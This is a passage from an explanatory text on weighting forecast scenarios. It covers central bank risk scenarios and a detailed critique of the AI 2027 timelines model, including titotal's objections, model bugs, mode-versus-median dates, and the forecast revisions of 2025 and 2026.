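∫ f(y) p(y) / (f(y) + p(y)) dy

This equals 0.5 if the two distributions are identical and approaches zero if they hardly overlap. They also require the central forecast to have at least as much weight as any other scenario, and add a small term that stops any weight from falling to zero.

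They tested the method on the Fed staff's scenarios from December 2007, the month the Great Recession began. One reference came from staff at the New York Fed, who were in close touch with banks and could see the stress in financial markets. As fitted by Adrian and colleagues, it gave a 25% chance that the economy would shrink in 2008. The other came from a survey of professional forecasters and gave only a 7% chance.

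| Scenario | Projected growth, 2008 | Weight, New York Fed reference | Weight, forecasters' reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central forecast | 1.3% | 24% | 31% |
| Credit crunch | −0.4% | 24% | 1% |
| Greater housing correction | 0.9% | 1% | 1% |
| Stronger domestic demand | 1.7% | 24% | 31% |
| More room to grow | 1.9% | 24% | 31% |
| Two others | 1.2% and 1.6% | 4% | 4% |

The weight on a credit crunch was 24% or 1%, depending on whose view of the risks was the reference. Recht's objection therefore still applies, because the method needs a good probability distribution to start from. Adrian and colleagues recommend reporting the weights under every reference that policymakers take seriously. A weight of "1% to 24%" is awkward to publish, but it shows how much the experts disagreed.

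Adrian and colleagues also warn that the weights are generally not probabilities. Housing was central to the crisis, but a housing slump received only 1% because that scenario was so close to the central forecast that it added little to the mixture. A credit crunch received 24%, the same weight as the central forecast and the most that the rules allowed. The weights are probabilities only if every distribution comes from the same model and the scenarios cover all possibilities without overlapping.

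The method is more convincing as a check on whether the scenarios cover enough of the risk. In 2007 even the best mixture fitted the New York Fed's reference poorly, because no scenario was severe enough. In December 2018, a calmer time, the scenarios matched one reference almost perfectly, with 48% of the weight on the central forecast and 7% on a financial recession.

A team at the Bank of England applied the same check to the three scenarios of April 2026. The combined scenarios captured about 87% of the inflation risk that businesses reported in a survey. For the Bank's interest rate, they covered only about the middle half of the distribution implied by market prices a year ahead. If that distribution were accurate, anyone who treated the outer scenarios as limits would be wrong about half the time.

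## The AI 2027 forecast: one curve, many runs and a year in the title

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a detailed story in which AI becomes superhuman during 2027. The group presented it as its best guess at how superhuman AI might arrive. A supplement forecast the arrival of the first "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company can do, but much faster and more cheaply. In the story, the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027.

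The supplement's simulations gave a wide range of dates. But readers of the story saw one year in the title and, in a note explaining the date, a chart with one rising curve.

### From task lengths to a date

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures them by the length of the tasks they can do. A system has an 80% time horizon of one hour if it succeeds 80% of the time at software tasks that take skilled people an hour. The note beside the chart cited METR's finding that horizons doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2024 and every four months after that.

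AI 2027 used two models. One extended METR's trend to the time horizon a superhuman coder would need, then added time for making the system cheap and fast. The other, "benchmarks and gaps", estimated when AI would master a set of research tasks and how long AI would then take to handle real work at an AI company. Both models assumed that AI would increasingly speed up AI research. Each model ran many times with randomly drawn parameters, and each run gave an arrival date for the superhuman coder.

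In the first model, Eli Lifland, one of its two main forecasters, gave a 45% weight to a curve on which every doubling is quicker than the last. Suppose the first doubling takes a time T₀ and each later one takes a fraction α less than the one before. Then n doublings take

T₀ × (1 − (1 − α)ⁿ) / α

Solving this for n, and using the fact that n doublings multiply the starting horizon H₀ by 2ⁿ, gives the horizon after a time t:

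H = H₀(1 − αt/T₀)^(ln 2/ln(1−α))

The central settings were a starting horizon (H₀) of 15 minutes, a first doubling time of 4.5 months and α = 0.1. With these settings, the horizon is about two hours after one year, 38 hours after two years, and five working years after three. It becomes infinite after 45 months, because infinitely many doublings, taking 4.5 months, 4.05 months, 3.6 months and so on, fit into that time. H₀ has no effect on that date, so an AI that started with a horizon of 15 nanoseconds would also reach an infinite horizon after 45 months.

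### What the runs had in common

The original model used H₀ = 15 minutes in every run and α = 0.1 in every run of this kind. The table shows how much α affects the number of months until the horizon reaches a required length, if the first doubling takes 4.5 months and any speed-up from AI doing research is left out. Lifland thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of about ten years, while Nikola Jurkovic, the other main forecaster, thought 1.5 months would be enough.

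| Required horizon | α = 0 (exponential) | α = 0.05 | α = 0.1 | α = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months | 45 | 36 | 29 | 24 |
| 10 years | 73 | 51 | 37 | 28 |
| 1,000 years | 103 | 62 | 41 | 29 |

With α = 0.1, the curve reaches a horizon of 1,000 years only a year after it reaches one of 1.5 months. The forecasters disagreed greatly about the horizon a superhuman coder needs, but on this curve their disagreement hardly affects the date.

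The runs fixed α but varied the first doubling time, with an 80% range of 2.5 to 9 months. This alone makes the top of the 80% range for the waiting time about 3.6 times the bottom. If α had also varied, with an 80% range of 0.05 to 0.15, the ratio would have been about 4.1, so fixing α narrowed the spread only moderately. The bigger problem is that a wrong α moves all these runs in the same direction. Lifland let α vary in an updated version of the model.

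Holding H₀ fixed mattered less, because halving it to 7.5 minutes adds one doubling, which delays a ten-year horizon by less than a month if α is 0.1 and by 4.5 months if growth is exponential. The AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* also argues that uncertainty about H₀ would make little difference.

A bug in the code was a more serious shared error. The model assumed that AI was already making research 1.1 times as fast and that a superhuman coder would make it 8.5 times as fast. Lifland meant the extra speed to grow exponentially from 0.1 to 7.5, which gives a total of 1.87 at the halfway point. The code applied the same rule to the total speed instead and gave 3.06. Fixing this made the median arrival date nine months later. More runs would not have revealed the bug, because every run used the same code.

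Running the model backwards revealed a flaw. In earlier years, the speed of research fell below 1, the speed without AI, as if AI had been slowing researchers down.

### Titotal's critique

That check came from a computational physicist, writing as titotal, who published a long critique of the forecast in June 2025. Titotal mainly objected that the forecast gave too much weight to the faster-than-exponential curve when the supplement gave no strong reason for choosing it over other curves. That curve becomes infinite within a few years whatever the starting point. Even the "exponential" runs grew faster than exponentially once the model added the speed-up from AI research.

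To show how little METR's measurements constrained the forecast, titotal fitted two curves to them. One used the formula above, with a starting horizon of 9.5 minutes, a first doubling time of 4.6 months and α = 0.084. The other also grew faster than exponentially but never became infinite. Each had three adjustable numbers, and they fitted the past data about equally well, but by 2030 the first gave an infinite horizon and the second a horizon of a few months.

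With only 11 data points, many other curves were possible. Titotal drew six, each with a plausible story behind it. On these curves, the superhuman coder arrives as soon as within a year or not at all. An ensemble that uses only two or three of these shapes leaves out most of this uncertainty.

The AI Futures Project disagreed with most of the critique but liked this part, writing that it would have fit on their own blog. They agreed that METR's data were weak evidence for a faster-than-exponential curve and said they relied more on two conceptual arguments. First, the horizon compares AI with people, so an AI that beats people at tasks of every length has an infinite horizon, which an exponential curve never reaches. Second, very long tasks mostly need the same general skills, such as planning and noticing mistakes, so extending the horizon from 1,000 to 2,000 years may take less progress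 than extending it from one minute to two.

The first argument is fairly good evidence that the trend must bend upwards eventually, if such an AI is possible. But it doesn't show when the bend starts or how sharp it is, and the date depends on both. Lifland's own intuition was that the formula bends too much at short horizons compared with long ones.

The authors also responded to the point about the starting horizon. They argued that the difficulty of a doubling should depend on the AI's current abilities, so anyone who lowers H₀ should also lengthen the first doubling time. This shifts the whole curve to later dates and removes the odd result with nanoseconds. The repair is reasonable, but users of the published model had to make it themselves.

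Titotal thought people shouldn't base life decisions on such a model and should look for plans that are robust to extreme uncertainty. The authors replied that everyone has to make some guess. Someone who starts law school, for example, is assuming that advanced AI probably won't make the degree useless before it pays off. They thought a flawed model combined with intuition was better than intuition alone. Recht and Manski had the same disagreement about economic forecasts. Here, though, titotal and the authors largely agreed that the model's ranges were too narrow. The authors accepted this "to some extent" and said they allowed for further uncertainty in their own forecasts.

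### A curve that no run produced

The chart in the story showed the horizons of past AI systems and a curve rising to several years by early 2027. Titotal discovered that the curve hadn't come from the model. Lifland had meant to plot a run from the model but didn't have time before the deadline. He instead used a simpler curve, on which each doubling would be 15% quicker than the last, and adjusted it to roughly fit the story's timeline.

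The code for this curve also had a bug, which the forecasters found well after the critique. It made each doubling of the horizon's logarithm 15% easier, instead of each doubling of the horizon. The logarithm doubles only a few times between eight seconds and a few years, so the curve bent less than intended. It rose too fast in 2025 but ended in about the same place as the intended curve. The chart also put the newest system, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at 30 minutes when its horizon was 15 minutes.

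When the authors finally plotted the curve against the model, they used only runs in which the superhuman coder arrived in March 2027. The published curve was at the edge of even these runs, though the curve they had intended to draw was fairly typical of them. They apologised and added model runs to a revised chart.

They also said that titotal exaggerated the importance of the mistake. The original caption described the 15% rule and did not attribute the curve to the model. They pointed out that the mistake had weakened their own case. When new AI systems came out in spring 2025, Scott Alexander, a co-author of the story, wrote that their horizons landed on the predicted curve. The model's central run was lower, so the same results would have been above it, which would have suggested even faster progress.

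That argument is right about the speed of progress, but a few months of data gave little evidence of whether doublings were getting quicker. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, said at the time that it was "way too early to call". The curve also had no range, so readers couldn't tell whether a result slightly above or below it meant anything.

### Why selected runs can't show confidence

Every run in the comparison reaches a superhuman coder in March 2027 because the authors chose runs that do. The lines would meet there whether such runs made up half of all the runs or one in a thousand, but someone who saw only those lines might think the model gave that date a high probability.

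Suppose the event happens in March 2027 in 30 of a model's 1,000 runs. The model then gives that month a 3% chance. A chart of only those 30 runs doesn't show this probability, because it leaves out the other 970.

The selected runs are still useful for showing what to look for along the way. Suppose 24 of the 30 selected runs and 194 of the other 970 have a horizon of more than an hour by the end of 2025. If real AI also passes an hour by then, 218 runs still match reality, and 24 of them arrive in March 2027, so the chance of that date rises from 3% to 11%. The real data would fit the selected runs well, but they would also fit many runs with other dates, and readers could see this only on a chart that includes those runs.

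Selecting runs by date is also a good way to learn how an early arrival could happen. Heuzé and Jahn did this with the nine runs that reached an ice-free Arctic day fastest, and reported how many runs they had started with.

### The most likely year, the median and the median settings

The authors had several dates for their forecast when they published AI 2027. The last row of the table shows how later corrections changed one of those dates.

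| Forecast | Date |
|---|---|
| Superhuman coder in the story | March 2027 |
| Authors' most likely year for AGI | 2027 |
| Median of the time-horizon model, Lifland's settings | August 2027 |
| Median of the benchmarks-and-gaps model, Lifland's settings | December 2028 |
| Kokotajlo's own median | 2028 |
| Lifland's own median | 2030 |
| Median from FutureSearch, another forecasting group | 2032 |
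| Time-horizon model after corrections | November 2029 |

The authors define AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The other rows are for the superhuman coder. Lifland's median was later than either model's median because he thought unknown mistakes and missing factors would mostly cause delays.

The most likely year, or mode, comes before the median when a forecast has a long tail of late dates. Suppose the median waiting time is five years and the logarithm of the waiting time has a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.8. The third year is then the most likely, with only a 14% chance, and the event has a 26% chance of happening by the end of that year. A story that places the event in that year would use the best single guess, but the event would probably happen later.

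Lifland said in a podcast interview, AXRP's *50* (2026), that the story's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. By the time they published it, that median had moved to 2028, but they kept 2027 in the story and its title. In November 2025 the authors added a note to the front page saying that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later.

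A third kind of date comes from a single run with every parameter at its median, and it can differ from the median of all the runs. Suppose two steps must happen one after the other, each with a median of one year and an 80% range from about three months to 3.6 years. A single run with both steps at their medians takes two years. Across many runs, the median total is nearly two and a half years, because long delays add more time than short ones save. The forecasters found little difference between the two figures in their time-horizon model, but warn that it can be large in other models.

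The corrections to that model came from titotal, another critic named Peter Johnson and, to a small extent, the authors themselves. They made its median 27 months later, moving it from August 2027 to November 2029, and lowered the probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%. The authors paid each critic $500. They called such revisions normal in a new field and stressed that 30% was still a substantial chance. Both points are reasonable, but a median that moves by more than two years after a few corrections was never precise enough to favour one month in 2027.

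### What newspapers made of a new model

AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model*, released at the end of December 2025, puts the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the AI 2027 models, largely because it assumes a smaller speed-up from AI before that point. Lifland's own forecast was very wide, with a 10% chance by mid-2027, a 50% chance by mid-2032 and a 90% chance by 2085.

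Several newspapers reported that the authors had delayed their prediction. In January 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* listed three kinds of mistake in the coverage. The Guardian, Inc and the Daily Mirror implied that the authors had once been confident about 2027. The Guardian, the Daily Mirror, the Independent and the Washington Post compared the old most likely year with the new model's output at median settings. They also treated the date on the model's website as Kokotajlo's view, although it was based on Lifland's settings.

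Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI moved from 2028 to December 2030, a delay of about two and a half years. Measuring from 2027, the year in the title, makes the delay look like three and a half years, because it compares a mode with a median.

The authors admitted that they hadn't displayed their old medians or their new most likely year very prominently. Journalists could have read the website more carefully, but the authors had also chosen a title that named 2027. A clearer chart would have shown the share of runs that had reached the milestone by each year, as in the Arctic example, with one staircase for each model and one for each author. Readers would have seen in April 2025 that the two models differed by 16 months and that Lifland expected a later date than either model gave.

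### The forecasts in 2026

The dates then moved earlier again. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo compared the story's numbers with reality in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) and estimated that progress was at about 65% of the story's pace, which they later raised to about 75%. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder", a slightly weaker milestone than the superhuman coder, from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's to mid-2030. Kokotajlo and Lifland changed their forecasts mainly because coding systems were improving faster than they had expected.

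In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added two more ways to estimate when coding would be automated, one based on how much AI speeds up programmers and the other on AI companies' revenue. All three methods gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo took as a reason to be somewhat more confident. But one person had guessed the parameters for all three, and the methods shared the rest of the model. As with climate models that share code, their agreement was weaker evidence than agreement among three independent estimates would have been.

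Brendan Halstead, the third author, trusted the model less. The model gave a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. Halstead thought this was too confident and lowered the figures to 60% and 80%. Such an adjustment can allow for errors shared by all the runs when nobody can measure them, but this one allowed only for later dates.

In November METR estimated that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. From these figures, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4%. They had moved their dates later in 2025 mainly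 by assuming a smaller speed-up, so their model had gone from overestimating the speed-up to underestimating it.

All the authors now expect a "superhuman AI researcher", which could replace a company's entire human research staff, to arrive in 2027. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. The update's subtitle says it "looks like" the intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, will happen in 2027 after all. That fits their forecast for the AI researcher, but it would be much too confident as a forecast for white-collar work.

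One of their methods was to keep only the runs in which AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 in November. The median arrival of the AI researcher in those runs is February 2027. Selecting runs by observed data can provide evidence about the date, unlike selecting them by end date. In work on the European Covid-19 hub, researchers similarly gave more weight to runs that had matched the real epidemic. But if fewer than 4% of the runs match the data, the model itself may be wrong, and those runs may match for the wrong reasons. Simpler extrapolations by Lifland and colleagues give dates from July 2027 to mid-2028, so February 2027 looks too early as a central estimate.

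METR's report also changed other people's forecasts. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, calls it a strong reason to expect AI research to be automated sooner and a more moderate reason to expect an intelligence explosion. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, collects similar reactions and notes that many people are sceptical. These forecasters agree partly because they read the same report, so if METR has overestimated the acceleration, most of them will be wrong too.

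Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, thinks people are changing their minds too quickly and suspects that more computing power for experiments explains part of the acceleration. Tadepalli also points out that the report concerns AI research, and that progress in other fields may depend on collecting data that an AI researcher can't produce. This is a good reason to keep separate probabilities for the AI researcher and for AI that outperforms experts in every field.

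Since August the group has also made all its forecasts conditional on AI advancing as fast as is technically possible, which makes them projections in the sense used for emissions scenarios. The group wants companies to pause or slow down, and if they do, a later arrival won't show that the forecast was wrong.

### Forecasters who were too slow

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts of advanced AI and found that most predicted slower progress than occurred. Titotal's critique could leave the opposite impression, that such forecasts are generally too early. Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less. Only the leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and only slightly.

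| Quantity | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test, by end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon by end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue by end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
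| First famous open mathematics problem solved by AI | About 2054 (median of AI researchers) | September 2026 |

These errors had a common cause. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress since 2024 would continue. Todd often chose a number halfway between the fast trend and the older, slower one, but the fast trend continued. Other forecasters who expected a return to the slower trend would have made the same error.

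One acceleration in AI lies behind all five misses, so they aren't independent tests. Todd also found that most forecasters had correctly expected little effect on employment and economic growth so far. The results are therefore good evidence that forecasters underestimated how fast AI's abilities would improve in this period, but they don't provide a correction that will work for the next period.

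Todd ranks AI 2027 among the most accurate forecasts, though by August 2026 progress was at only 70% to 90% of the pace it described. AI 2027 underestimated revenue. It had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Someone who dismissed the story in 2025 because of its faulty curve, and relied on the superforecasters instead, would have had a less accurate forecast.

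A calibrated range for the arrival of advanced AI must therefore allow for shared error in both directions. The bug in the original model made every run too early, while caution about the recent trend made forecasts too late in much of the wider field. Lifland's habit of moving dates later to allow for unknown mistakes looked right at the end of 2025 but much less so a year later.

The record is also much better for some questions than for others. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, finds that most of the technical predictions in Kokotajlo's earlier scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, held up, but most of those about politics and culture did not. There was a similar miss in the AI 2027 scenario, where China had merged its AI projects and made computing power a priority by mid-2026. The AI Futures Project found no sign of this in August. Whether an AI researcher arrives in 2027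 may now depend on whether governments and companies decide to slow down, and a good record of forecasting test scores is little help in predicting that.
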